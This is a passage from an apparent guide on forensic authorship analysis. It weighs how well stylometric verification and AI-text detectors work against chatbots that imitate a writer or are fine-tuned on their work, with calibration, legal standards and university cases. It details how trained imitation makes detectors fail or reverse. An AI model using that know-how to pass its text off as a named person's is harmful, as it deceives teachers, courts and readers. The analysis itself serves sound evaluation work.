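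The two studies differed in the task and the judge. Zeng and Nini's imitations had the content of a stranger's email, so the subject didn't point to the target, and masking hid most of it anyway. Wang and colleagues' imitations had the content of the target's own email, and their classifiers had access to every word. Both tasks are realistic. A murderer who texts a victim's family has to invent the content, but a chatbot's essay on a set topic has the content of a real essay on that topic. The teacher should therefore use a masked method, or find out how often the method accepts as Marta's an essay that a chatbot wrote without samples of her writing.

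The fan fiction result needs a different explanation, because those rewrites also kept a stranger's content. BigBird judged extracts of only about 250 tokens, half the length of Zeng and Nini's questioned tweets. AdHominem's inconclusive scores also suggest that neural networks differ in how easily imitations mislead them. Alperin and colleagues checked whether each rewrite kept the meaning of the original story, but not whether it had borrowed sentences from the target author's work. Copying is an obvious possibility, given Gemini's result.

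They also found that BigBird often stopped recognising a text's real author after a model paraphrased the text without being told to imitate anyone. This happened with 23% of the fan fiction and 90% of the tweets. If Marta wrote her essay and then had a chatbot improve the English, a verification method could easily misclassify it as somebody else's.

How much a match helps her depends on how often an imitation would match too. Against the suspicion that a model imitated her, the likelihood ratio is

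share of genuine texts accepted / share of imitations accepted

Gupta and Ishihara chose people whose genuine reviews all fell within the threshold of one another, so the match rate for genuine reviews in their test is 100%. A match is then 40 times as likely if the person wrote the review as if Claude Opus did (100 / 2.5), but only 3 times as likely as if Gemini did (100 / 32.5). With Wang and colleagues' classifiers on emails, the ratio would be about 1 even if they accepted every genuine email, so a match would be no evidence that the person wrote the email. None of the four studies used student essays, so the teacher would have to measure how often imitations of Marta match, using the chatbots that existed when she wrote her essay.

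## Testing it against models trained on a writer's work

Those four studies tested imitation from instructions and samples, without changing the models. Someone with years of a person's letters, posts or books can also train a model on them.

### What training changes

Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the person's actual words more probable. It does so by reducing a quantity called the loss:

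loss = −(log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})) / T

The training loss adds up the negative log probability of every word in the text. Suppose a model trains on Hamilton's essays and gives "upon" a probability of 0.01 at a place where he used it. With logs to base 10, that word adds 2 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.30, the word adds only 0.52. Training therefore moves the parameters towards Hamilton's use of "upon" even if nobody has noticed the habit, whereas a person writing a prompt would have to notice it first.

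Instruction tuning also limits the effect of samples in a prompt, because it has already concentrated the model's probabilities on the wording of a helpful reply. In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) had a model imitate 50 bloggers and measured the similarity of the texts with LUAR. The prompts did have an effect, since imitations of different bloggers were easy to tell apart. But the imitations scored only about 0.5 for similarity to the target's real posts, while posts by two unrelated bloggers scored 0.63. Sawant concludes that closing the gap probably requires training.

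Training on a writer's work may also undo some effects of instruction tuning, which would weaken detectors as well as register tests. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, found that GPTZero and Pangram mostly classified text from base models as human, but not text from the tuned versions of those models.

### Detectors that point the wrong way

Gao, Li and colleagues tested this on a collection called StyloBench in *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (2025). They used seven detectors that need no training of their own. Most measure how predictable a text is to a language model, on the assumption that machine text is easier to predict. Fast-DetectGPT, for example, compares the words in a text with alternatives a model might have chosen.

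The researchers ran the detectors on three kinds of material. The ordinary texts came from an existing collection that covers Wikipedia, Reddit and other sources. For the blogs, four large chatbots received one to three posts by a blogger and continued the opening of another. For the literature, three smaller base models trained on the works of Jane Austen, Charles Dickens, Fyodor Dostoyevsky, Plato, Bernard Shaw, Jonathan Swift or Mark Twain, and then continued passages they had not trained on. Only the literary part therefore tests trained imitation. These are the AUCs:

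| Texts | Model | Average of seven detectors | Fast-DetectGPT | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Cohere | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary | ChatGPT | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary | Davinci | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary | BLOOMZ | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Imitated blogs | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| Imitated blogs | Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| Imitated blogs | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
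| Imitated blogs | GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Imitated literature | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Imitated literature | Phi-4 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Imitated literature | Qwen3-4B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The averages understate the drop because one detector, Entropy, did worse than guessing on ordinary text and improved on literature. Without it, the average falls from 0.96 on Cohere's texts to 0.25 on Qwen3-4B's literary imitations.

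An AUC of 0.09 means that Fast-DetectGPT scored the real author's passage as more machine-like in 91% of pairs, far worse than guessing.

Training on the author may not fully explain the results. StyloBench has no literary continuations from the same three models before that training, and Reinhart and colleagues found that base models already use many features at close to human rates. The ordinary texts also came from older models. A very low AUC isn't a sign of good imitation, since the smallest of the three models had the lowest AUCs.

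### Why the cue reverses

Gao and colleagues attribute the failure to what they call feature inversion, in which a cue that indicates machine text in ordinary prose indicates human text in personalised prose. A detector that relies on such a cue therefore classifies personalised prose backwards.

Variety seems to be part of the cue. The researchers turned words and sentences into points in a mathematical space and estimated how many dimensions the points of each text spread across. A higher number means more varied words, or sentences that jump more from one subject to another. They compared news stories with machine continuations, and passages by Austen with imitations by Phi-4:

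| | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| News, words | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| Austen, words | 12.0 | 13.1 |
| News, sentences | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Austen, sentences | 4.4 | 5.4 |

In the news stories, the human text was more varied, which is the pattern most detectors rely on. In the Austen passages, the imitation was more varied and less coherent. The Austen result fits Zeng and Nini's finding that people repeat themselves more than their imitators do, but a small model that can't keep a story coherent would produce the same result.

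To find the reversed cue directly, Gao and colleagues represented each text by the internal activity of GPT-2, an early language model, which gives a list of numbers. Let v be the difference between a machine text and a human text in ordinary prose, and u the same difference in personalised prose. For any direction w in this space, they calculated

q(w) = (w · v) × (w · u)

The product is positive if machine texts lie further along w than human texts in both kinds of prose, and negative if they lie further along in one and less far in the other. The researchers chose the direction for which these products had the lowest total over many sets of texts. Across 45 groups of texts, the gap between human and machine texts along this direction closely tracked how well each detector did. The detectors could also separate meaningless shuffled words when the researchers sorted them by this direction,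 but did little better than guessing when the sorting used an unrelated one.

Memorisation may explain some of the reversal in the literary texts. The detectors measured predictability with GPT-J, a 2021 model trained partly on old books from Project Gutenberg, which also supplied the literary passages. If GPT-J had partly memorised *Pride and Prejudice*, Austen's own sentences would look suspiciously predictable. Fast-DetectGPT did score lower on Austen than on any of the other six authors, whichever model did the imitating. But memorisation can't explain the reversals on the blogs, because all four chatbots were compared with the same thousand human posts, and several detectors reversed only on GPT-4o's imitations.

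### Why knowing about the reversal is not enough

A detector that is nearly always wrong is still useful to someone who knows this, because they can reverse its scores. Reversal turns an AUC of a into 1 − a, so Fast-DetectGPT's 0.09 on Qwen3-4B becomes 0.91, which is higher than its 0.85 on Davinci's ordinary text.

The difficulty is knowing when to reverse them. Suppose that Marta's teacher has a detector whose scores fall into three bands, with these invented shares:

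| Score | Marta, unaided | Ordinary chatbot | Model trained on her essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 1% | 70% |
| Middle | 60% | 19% | 28% |
| High | 20% | 80% | 2% |

A low score is 20 times as likely if Marta wrote the essay as if an ordinary chatbot did, but 3.5 times as likely if a model trained on her essays wrote it as if she did. The same score is therefore evidence that she wrote the essay when the alternative is an ordinary chatbot, and evidence that she didn't when the alternative is the trained model. To interpret it, the teacher would need to know how a machine would have produced the essay, which the wording was supposed to help establish.

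If the teacher considers the two kinds of machine text equally likely, low and high scores are both weak evidence of a machine, with likelihood ratios of about 1.8 and 2. A middling score is evidence that Marta wrote the text, by about 2.6 to 1. In a real case the teacher also wouldn't know the shares, because the reversal depends on the writer. Lastde, another of the seven detectors, had an AUC of 0.15 on Llama's imitations of Austen and 0.87 on the same model's imitations of Dostoyevsky.

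Detectors that learn from examples have a different weakness, which is that they can do poorly on kinds of text they weren't trained on. Gao and colleagues trained one on the ordinary texts, and it reached an AUC of 0.999 on them but only 0.53 on the literary imitations. After training on literary imitations, it scored 0.9996 on new ones but only 0.68 on the blogs. An examiner who can produce imitations in the same way as the suspect can therefore detect them very well. To do this, the teacher would have to train several models on Marta's earlier essays and hope that one resembles the model she might have used.

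### Readers and detectors on single-author models

Small base models often write poor stories, so StyloBench provides little evidence about whether a reader would believe the imitation. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested imitations on readers in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 prize-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same brief, which included 20 samples of the author's prose and a description of the style.

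For 30 of the authors, all living, the researchers also trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works, leaving out the passages the excerpts were modeled on. Readers then saw a human and a machine excerpt side by side, without labels, and chose the better written one or the one closer to the author's style. For questions of style, they could also see a genuine passage by the author. The expert readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people.

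The published odds ratios need some translation. Experts favoured the trained models on style with an odds ratio of 8.16, which sounds as if they chose the machine eight times as often. The figure divides the odds of choosing the machine excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. If p is the share of choices that went to the machine, that makes

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore corresponds to a share of 74%. The shares for all the comparisons are:

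| Readers and question | Machine chosen, prompted models | Machine chosen, trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

Training reversed the experts' verdict on both questions, and detectors rarely flagged the resulting excerpts. Pangram flagged 97% of the excerpts from prompted models but 3% of those from trained models. GPTZero flagged 91% and 0%, respectively. Neither detector flagged any of the human excerpts.

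Three per cent is one excerpt out of 30, so the true rate could be as high as about 17%, but the gap between prompted and trained excerpts is far too large to be due to chance. A clean result from Pangram is about 33 times as likely for a human excerpt as for a prompted one (100 / 3), but hardly more likely for a human excerpt than for a trained one (100 / 97).

The researchers think that training removes the quirks that mark prose as machine-written. In excerpts from prompted models, the density of clichés accounted for 16% of the link between a high Pangram score and the experts' dislike. In excerpts from trained models, it accounted for almost none. Copying is an unlikely explanation, because the trained models' excerpts shared few word sequences with the writers' passages, unlike Gemini's imitations of Amazon reviewers.

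These results don't show that a trained model can pass as the author. The human excerpts were imitations too, so readers were choosing between two imitators, and nobody ran a verification method on the results. The detectors also date from 2025. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that a current version, Pangram 4.1, caught 97% of fully machine-written texts in public test collections and flagged none of 9,687 human ones. Those collections mostly pair human documents with ordinary AI output, so these rates may not hold for a model trained on one author.

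### How much writing an imitator needs

Few people have published as much as Salman Rushdie. Gao and colleagues did not train models on the bloggers because each had written too few posts. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no link between the amount of text per author and readers' preferences, but their smallest collection was still an author's complete works. Neither study shows what a model would learn from a dozen student essays.

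Cost is less of an obstacle, since training a model on one author's work and generating a novel's length of text cost a median of $81. Gupta and Ishihara still tested only prompting, because they expect wrongdoers to prefer methods that take little technical skill. That expectation is reasonable for a student with one essay due, but weaker for someone who plans to write as another person for months, as Jamie Starbuck did.

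For prolific writers, the original training may already have taught a model some of what it would learn from further training on their work. Desai and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 single Reddit comments, with no list of candidates, and asked who wrote them. It named the right account for 69% of the comments by the most active users. The comments were newer than the model's training data, so it must have recognised the users from what they had written before.

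The researchers then gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the names of 565 Reddit accounts and the forums they used, and had it write two comments as each. It attributed at least one of its own imitations to the target for 45% of the accounts that it knew well and had identified from real comments, and for none of the accounts that it neither knew nor had identified. The same model wrote and judged the comments, so another judge might be harder to fool. Still, someone may be able to imitate a person with a large public record without having any of their writing.

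### What still separates trained imitations

Imitations by trained models can sometimes be detected. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Trigram–Cosine Stylometric Delta*, Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya (2025) used three sets of Russian diary entries: one by the writer Mikhail Prishvin, one by 20 random diarists, and one by more than a hundred people writing about their work. They trained versions of Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, on each set and had them write new entries. They also prompted four other models to write as Prishvin.

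Burrows's Delta, in its usual form, did not separate the main trained imitations from the real diaries. The researchers then replaced single words with trigrams (runs of three words) and compared the overall pattern of their rates using cosine distance. This version separated the human and machine diaries in all three sets.

They scored each method on how well it grouped the texts by origin, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect grouping and about 0 for chance. The trigram version scored 0.70, ordinary Delta 0.53, and a neural classifier trained for the task 0.28.

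Their explanation is that a trained model picks up a writer's words more easily than the way the writer links them. Many of the most common trigrams in the real diaries were connecting phrases such as "о том, что" ("about the fact that"), which the imitations used less consistently. LambdaG also gets much of its evidence from sequences of function words, so it might still work on such imitations for the same reason.

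The evidence is thin, and the researchers call it preliminary. Each of the eleven collections counted as a single point, so moving one would noticeably change the score. The trained models also wrote some nonsense, and a better model might link its phrases more convincingly.

Sample length probably mattered as much as trigrams, since each collection contributed 6,000 tokens, roughly ten essays the length of Marta's. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) likewise reports that stylistic differences survive rewriting that defeats ordinary detectors, and that an analyst who pools many texts can again separate human from machine writing.

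Pooling texts helps here for the same reason as with bot accounts. Even if a trained imitation were so close to the real writer that a method had an AUC of only 0.55 on a single text, averaging its scores over 100 independent texts would raise the AUC to about 0.90.

It is unknown whether verification methods would benefit in the same way. No study published in 2026 seems to have run an independent verification method, such as LambdaG or the impostors method, on imitations by models trained on a named person's writing. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Bahja and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It trained a program to judge whether two passages share an author, then rewarded a story-writing model for high scores from that program. The model's stories in the manner of Twain, Austen, Dickens and Thomas Hardy averaged 0.893 out of 1,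 but those scores came from the same program used to train the model.

Marta's teacher has only one essay, so there is nothing to pool it with. Dan is in a better position if the doubtful messages span months and one source wrote them all.

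## Weighing the result and stating it

Marta's teacher may have several numbers, such as a register score, a detector's percentage and a verification score that compares the essay with Marta's earlier ones. None of these is the probability that a machine wrote the essay, although some look like it. Turnitin, for example, describes its percentage as the share of a document's text that its software attributes to AI. A score of 100% means that the software classed all the text it examined as AI writing. It doesn't measure how often the software gives honest essays the same score.

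### From a score to a likelihood ratio

Calibration converts scores into likelihood ratios, using texts whose origin is known. The simplest way is to count how many known pairs score in the same range as the text in question. Suppose an analyst runs a verification method on 200 pairs of essays by the same student and 200 pairs by different students. Marta's essay gets a score in a range that contains 40 (20%) of the same-writer pairs and 8 (4%) of the different-writer pairs. A score in that range is therefore 5 times as likely if Marta wrote the essay as if another student did. (All numbers in this section without a named source are invented.)

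Counting depends on where the analyst draws the edges of the range, so researchers usually fit a smooth curve instead. Zeng and Nini used logistic regression, which in its simplest form gives

log LR = a + b × score

The software chooses a and b so that the known answers are as probable as possible. If the test set contains unequal numbers of the two kinds of pair, the analyst has to subtract the log of their ratio, because that imbalance comes from how the analyst built the test.

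In the LambdaG example with the phrase "it would be greatly appreciated if", the raw total was 1.86, or a ratio of 72. If calibration gave a = −0.3 and b = 0.5, the log would be −0.3 + 0.5 × 1.86 = 0.63, and the ratio only about 4. Raw totals can be too large because neighbouring words tend to occur together, so adding up their logs counts some evidence more than once. Mosteller and Wallace shrank their odds on the *Federalist* papers for a similar reason.

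Calibration leaves the texts in the same order, so the AUC stays the same and the method gets no better at telling them apart. It also can't justify more certainty than the test set supports. A ratio of 5,000 implies that a given score turns up very rarely among the wrong kind of text, and 200 pairs are far too few to show that.

The result also applies only to the two hypotheses that the test set represents. Zeng and Nini's ratios compare "the same author" with "a different author". If the teacher suspects that a chatbot imitated Marta, a ratio of 5 in her favour against other students doesn't show whether she or the chatbot wrote the text. To test that, the analyst would have to calibrate again, with imitations of students in place of essays by other students.

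### Why the analyst reports the ratio

Suppose a school collects 1,000 essays, of which 5% are machine written. A method that catches 90% of the machine essays and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones would flag, on average, 45 of the 50 machine essays and 9.5 of the 950 human ones. About 83% of the flagged essays (45 / 54.5) would be machine written.

In the example, about 17% of the flagged essays are honest, even though only 1% of honest essays get a flag, because there are 19 honest essays for every machine-written essay. Inferring from the 1% rate that a flagged student is 99% likely to have cheated is a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

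The 83% also depends on how many of the school's essays are machine written. It would be 48% if only 1% of them were, and 99% if half were, though the method's likelihood ratio would be 90 / 1 in every case. An analyst who told the teacher "83%" would be assuming a rate of cheating in the class, which the analyst has no special knowledge of. The teacher might then take into account that Marta had time to write the essay and discussed it fluently afterwards, without knowing whether the analyst had already allowed for that.

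The starting odds aren't always low, either. If Holzwarth and colleagues are right that a model helped with 68% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, the starting odds that a model had any part in one of those abstracts are about 2 to 1 in favour.

### What imitation does to the numbers

Suppose the people who use a machine have it imitate their own writing, and the share of machine essays the method flags falls from 90% to 30%. The method then flags 15 of the 50 machine essays and still flags 9.5 of the human ones, so about 61% of flagged essays are machine written.

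The likelihood ratio of a flag falls from 90 to 30, which is still substantial evidence. The ratio of a clean result changes far more in its practical effect:

ratio of a clean result = share of machine texts missed / share of human texts not flagged

Before imitation it is 0.10 / 0.99, or 0.10, so a clean result makes a machine about ten times less likely. With imitation it is 0.70 / 0.99, or 0.71, which is hardly worth mentioning. The table gives the chance that an essay is machine written after each result:

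| Share of essays that are machine written | Flagged, 90% caught | Flagged, 30% caught | Not flagged, 90% caught | Not flagged, 30% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 23% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 83% | 61% | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 96% | 88% | 2.5% | 15% |
| 50% | 99% | 97% | 9% | 41% |

Imitation makes a detector miss more machine-written essays, but it doesn't change the essays students wrote themselves, so the false positive rate stays the same. Tests on models that aren't imitating anyone therefore overstate the evidence from both a flag and a pass, especially a pass. They are most misleading for a teacher who clears an essay because a detector passed it.

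Some students will imitate and others will paste in whatever the chatbot produces. If the 50 machine essays were split evenly, the method would flag 30, and three-quarters of those would come from students who didn't attempt imitation. Of the 20 it missed, 17 or 18 would be imitations. Nobody knows the real split, so the analyst should give a separate ratio for each kind of machine text instead of an average.

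### How commercial detectors do in independent tests

The invented fall from 90% to 30% is mild by comparison with some measured ones. The studies behind this table had no stake in the detectors. For the emails, "flagged" means that GPTZero did not class the email as human:

| Detector and study | Texts | Flagged | Ratio of a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, Karr and colleagues | Abstracts written by Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 0.03 |
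| Pangram, Karr and colleagues | Human abstracts rewritten by Gemini 3 Flash | 64% | 0.36 |
| Pangram, Chakrabarty and colleagues | Literary imitations, prompted | 97% | 0.03 |
| Pangram, Chakrabarty and colleagues | Literary imitations, trained | 3% | 0.97 |
| GPTZero, Chakrabarty and colleagues | Literary imitations, prompted | 91% | 0.09 |
| GPTZero, Chakrabarty and colleagues | Literary imitations, trained | 0% | 1.00 |
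| GPTZero, Wang and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash emails, no samples of the person's writing | 98% | 0.02 |
| GPTZero, Wang and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash emails, five samples | 46% | 0.54 |

The same studies found almost no false positives, but treating the rate as exactly zero would wrongly make the likelihood ratio infinite. If a method flags none of n human texts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false positive rate is about 3 / n. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of Desai and colleagues' 9,687 human texts, so that limit is 0.03%. With a catch rate of 97%, a flag has a likelihood ratio of at least about 3,000 on texts like those, which is strong evidence for ordinary chatbot prose.

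The result is strong evidence only if the questioned text resembles the human texts in the test. Most of those texts were professional prose, so the false positive rate for a non-native writer like Marta could be much higher. None of these studies measured that rate.

Turnitin has said that it wrongly flags fewer than 1% of documents in which it finds a substantial amount of AI writing. Even if Turnitin's figure is right, an error rate of 1% would give a student who hands in 40 honest essays over a degree a 33% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.99⁴⁰), if the errors are independent. If Marta's formal English causes the errors, they will recur in her essays.

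### Why the three kinds of evidence do not multiply

If the ratios from a register test, a test for a model's habits and a comparison with Marta's known essays were multiplied, as Mosteller and Wallace did with separate words, the result would usually be far too strong.

Suppose that the register test flags 800 of 1,000 machine essays and 80 of 1,000 human ones, for a ratio of 10, and that a test for model habits does equally well. Multiplying gives 100. But both tests respond to noun-heavy prose, so the human essays that fail one tend to fail the other. If 60 of the 80 human essays fail both, along with 720 of the 800 machine essays, the ratio for two flags is 72% / 6%, or 12. The general rule is

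LR(A and B) = LR(A) × LR(B, given A)

Here the second test has a ratio of only 1.2 given the first, so it adds almost nothing, although on its own it looks as good as the first.

Verification scores also overlap with the others, though less obviously. If LUAR partly detects machine text, as Zeng and Nini suspect, then its rejection of the essay and a detector's flag could be the same observation reported twice. LambdaG has less of this problem. Still, if Marta wrote the essay and a chatbot polished it, the polishing would change its nouns, function words and habitual phrases, and all three tests could count against her.

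One remedy is to calibrate the scores together:

log LR = a + b₁ × register score + b₂ × model-habit score + b₃ × verification score

If two scores carry the same information, the fitting splits the weight between them, so that information isn't counted twice. The fitting needs a good number of texts of known origin with all three scores, including texts produced in the way the teacher suspects. Without such a set, the analyst should give the ratio from the test with the best-measured error rates and mention the other tests without claiming that they strengthen it.

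Mikros recommends that analysts look for agreement between several methods. This sensibly guards against a bug or a badly chosen feature in one of them, but it doesn't help with a writer like Marta when the methods all rely on the same clues.

### What courts ask of an expert

In American federal courts, the standard for expert testimony comes from two Supreme Court rulings, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) and *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999). As Mikros summarises it, a judge considers whether:

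- someone can test the technique;
- it has been through peer review and publication;
- it has a known or potential error rate;
- standards control how experts apply it;
- the relevant scientific community generally accepts it.

Mikros doubts that current detectors meet these requirements, mainly because of high error rates in studies from 2023 and 2024. The newer tests weaken that argument for ordinary chatbot prose. But a detector no longer has a single error rate, because the rate depends on how someone produced the machine text, which is often the point in dispute. Standards are another problem, since a company can change its detector between the accusation and the trial.

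A linguist who relies on a detector when testifying has to show, under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, that the method is reliable. The rules leave a gap for witnesses who aren't experts. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) presents the argument of Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit. A teacher who reads a detector's score to a court without knowing how the program works would be in much the same position.

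Proposed Rule 707 would have closed the gap by applying the standards of Rule 702 to such output. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026. Some commenters said the problem did not yet exist, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said it was already arising in criminal cases. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) declined to move the rule forward. It rewrote the rule and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn.

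Rule 707 is not law and may never be. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said any version was more than three years away at the earliest. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The committee's draft note is still a useful checklist for an analyst. Under it, judges would consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it, and whether someone can reproduce the output. For Marta, the first two would mean training on essays by adult learners of English and, if the accusation is imitation, testing on imitations.

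The committee has also drafted Rule 901(c), on fabricated evidence, which it is holding back in case courts come to need it. Suppose that Marta sues Dan and produces the boiler message to prove that she reported the fault. To get an inquiry under the draft rule, Dan would need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI had fabricated the message. Saying that AI can write text messages would not be enough. If he met that standard, Marta would have to show that the message was more likely than not authentic. The draft leaves open whether a message counts as fabricated if Marta sent it herself but had a chatbot write the wording.

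Mikros expects defence lawyers to raise doubts about documents by pointing out that a model could have written them. The committee's note cites *United States v. Peterson*, a 2019 federal appeal ruling that upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the case. The possibility of imitation matters only as far as someone can give a reason to think it happened.

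English courts ask similar questions. Under the Criminal Practice Directions, judges should consider the quality of an expert's data, the validity of the methods, and whether the opinion takes proper account of the margin of uncertainty. English judges have also been wary of likelihood ratios that lack good data. In *R v T* (2010), the Court of Appeal quashed a murder conviction after a footwear examiner had used likelihood ratios based on uncertain figures without setting out the calculation in the report. Many forensic scientists objected to the ruling. A text analyst can still easily address the court's concern about openness by printing the counts behind every ratio.

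### What happened in two university cases

Universities don't have to follow the rules of evidence, and courts that review their decisions mostly ask whether the process was fair and the finding had support. Two American cases had opposite outcomes.

Orion Newby, a first-year student on the autism spectrum at Adelphi University in New York, denied using AI for a history essay. According to *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat*, Turnitin had supposedly given the essay a score of 100%, but the violation report did not explain how. Newby's only help had come from a tutor in a university programme for autistic students. Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, ruled for Newby on 28 January. As Newsday quotes the decision, the university's finding was "without valid basis and devoid of reason".

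Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record for Student* explains that Adelphi promised students an advisor and a real hearing but provided neither, and that the same administrator decided both the case and the appeal. Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education* adds that the university did not consider Newby's evidence.

The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, a doctoral student, over an exam in August 2024, after faculty members said that the answers showed signs of AI. A federal court dismissed Yang's lawsuit in October 2025 because Yang had received detailed notice, an advocate, the chance to present evidence and an appeal, according to Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case*. Brown (2026) reports in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* that the Minnesota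 Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion in February 2026, finding that substantial evidence supported it. Under that test, the court decides only whether the record could reasonably support the university's finding, so the ruling doesn't establish that faculty members can recognise a chatbot's answers, or how often they are wrong.

TechSpot reports that a homework assignment Yang submitted the year before contained a leftover instruction to rewrite the text more casually, as a foreign student would. Yang, who said the AI had only checked the English, received a warning. Such an instruction is much stronger evidence than any register score, since people hardly ever write one into their own homework. It still doesn't settle who wrote the draft, because someone could give the same instruction for a text they wrote themselves.

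In England and Wales, students can take complaints to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* describes an international student whom a university found guilty after a Turnitin result. The student said that they had only searched Google for synonyms. The adjudicator criticised the university for not considering whether the tool might be less reliable for non-native speakers. This is also a question of choosing the right comparison texts. In another case, the adjudicator found that a university had relied too heavily on an oral examination, which the student said took place some time after the essay.

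Many universities decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, so a probability above 50% is enough. In the example with imitation, a flag alone brings the probability to 61%. A university that punished every flagged student would therefore meet the standard but be wrong about nearly two in five of them.

### A wording for the conclusion

Phrases such as "consistent with AI" tell the reader almost nothing, because honest essays can be consistent with AI too. A useful conclusion names the hypotheses, gives the counts and leaves the final probability to the person who decides. Here is one for a fictional essay by Marta, with invented figures:

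> I compared the essay with 400 essays written under supervision by students on the same course, including adult learners of English, and with 400 essays that chatbots available at the time wrote on the same questions. The detector flagged Marta's essay, 4 of the student essays (1%) and 360 of the chatbot essays (90%). The flag is therefore about 90 times as likely if a chatbot wrote the essay as if a student wrote it unaided, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 35 to 330 because only 4 student essays were flagged. When the chatbots imitated samples of Marta's earlier essays, the detector flagged 30% of the results, so the ratio falls to about 30. The detector also flagged 60% of student essays that a chatbot had polished, so the flag is little help in telling whether a chatbot wrote the essay or only corrected its English. I cannot say how probable it is that a chatbot wrote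 this essay, because that also depends on evidence I have not examined, such as Marta's drafts and what she says about them.

Some analysts add a verbal label. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes' 2015 guideline, for example, describes ratios from 10 to 100 as giving "moderate support". A label makes the result easier to read, but the number should stay beside it because people interpret "moderate" very differently.

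For Dan's 34-word message, an honest statement would be: "The message is too short for any method I have tested to distinguish Marta's writing from a chatbot's, so my examination does not change the odds that Marta wrote it." This corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the odds where they started, in Marta's favour. It does not mean that the chances are fifty-fifty, as Dan might assume.

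## Looking for evidence outside the wording, and deciding who answers for the text

Dan could settle the boiler question without statistics by ringing Marta. Her teacher could ask to see notes and earlier drafts. Notes and drafts are provenance records, meaning evidence of a text's origin from outside its wording. In 2026 several publishers and literary agents had to decide how far to trust such records after editors, journalists or readers suspected that AI had written a novel. All the authors involved deny using AI to write their books.

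### *Shy Girl*

Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2025. It sold well, and Hachette published it in Britain that autumn and planned an American edition for April 2026. Readers had been complaining about the prose for months. According to Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026), Hachette withdrew the book in March, shortly after the *New York Times* approached it with evidence of AI use. The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves* reports, citing the *Times*, that Hachette had investigated and concluded that AI had generated large portions of the book.

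Ballard denied using AI personally. According to the University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026), she said that an acquaintance she had hired to work on the self-published version had used AI tools on it. Other accounts call this person a friend or, in The New Publishing Standard, a freelance editor. Ballard said she was taking legal action.

If her account is right, a model polished a human draft, and a detector can't reliably distinguish that from a draft a machine wrote. Her account could be tested against the manuscript as it stood before the other person worked on it.

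Hachette, the publisher, made the decision and cited its commitment to "original creative expression and storytelling", which sets no threshold. Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry, told Publishers Weekly that such decisions tend to reflect a market position more than an ethical principle. The consultant Thad McIllroy objected that Ballard had no chance to defend herself. Hachette also uses AI for tasks it classes as "operational" rather than "creative", and admits that the line between the two can be difficult to draw.

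### Jerry Falade's book deal

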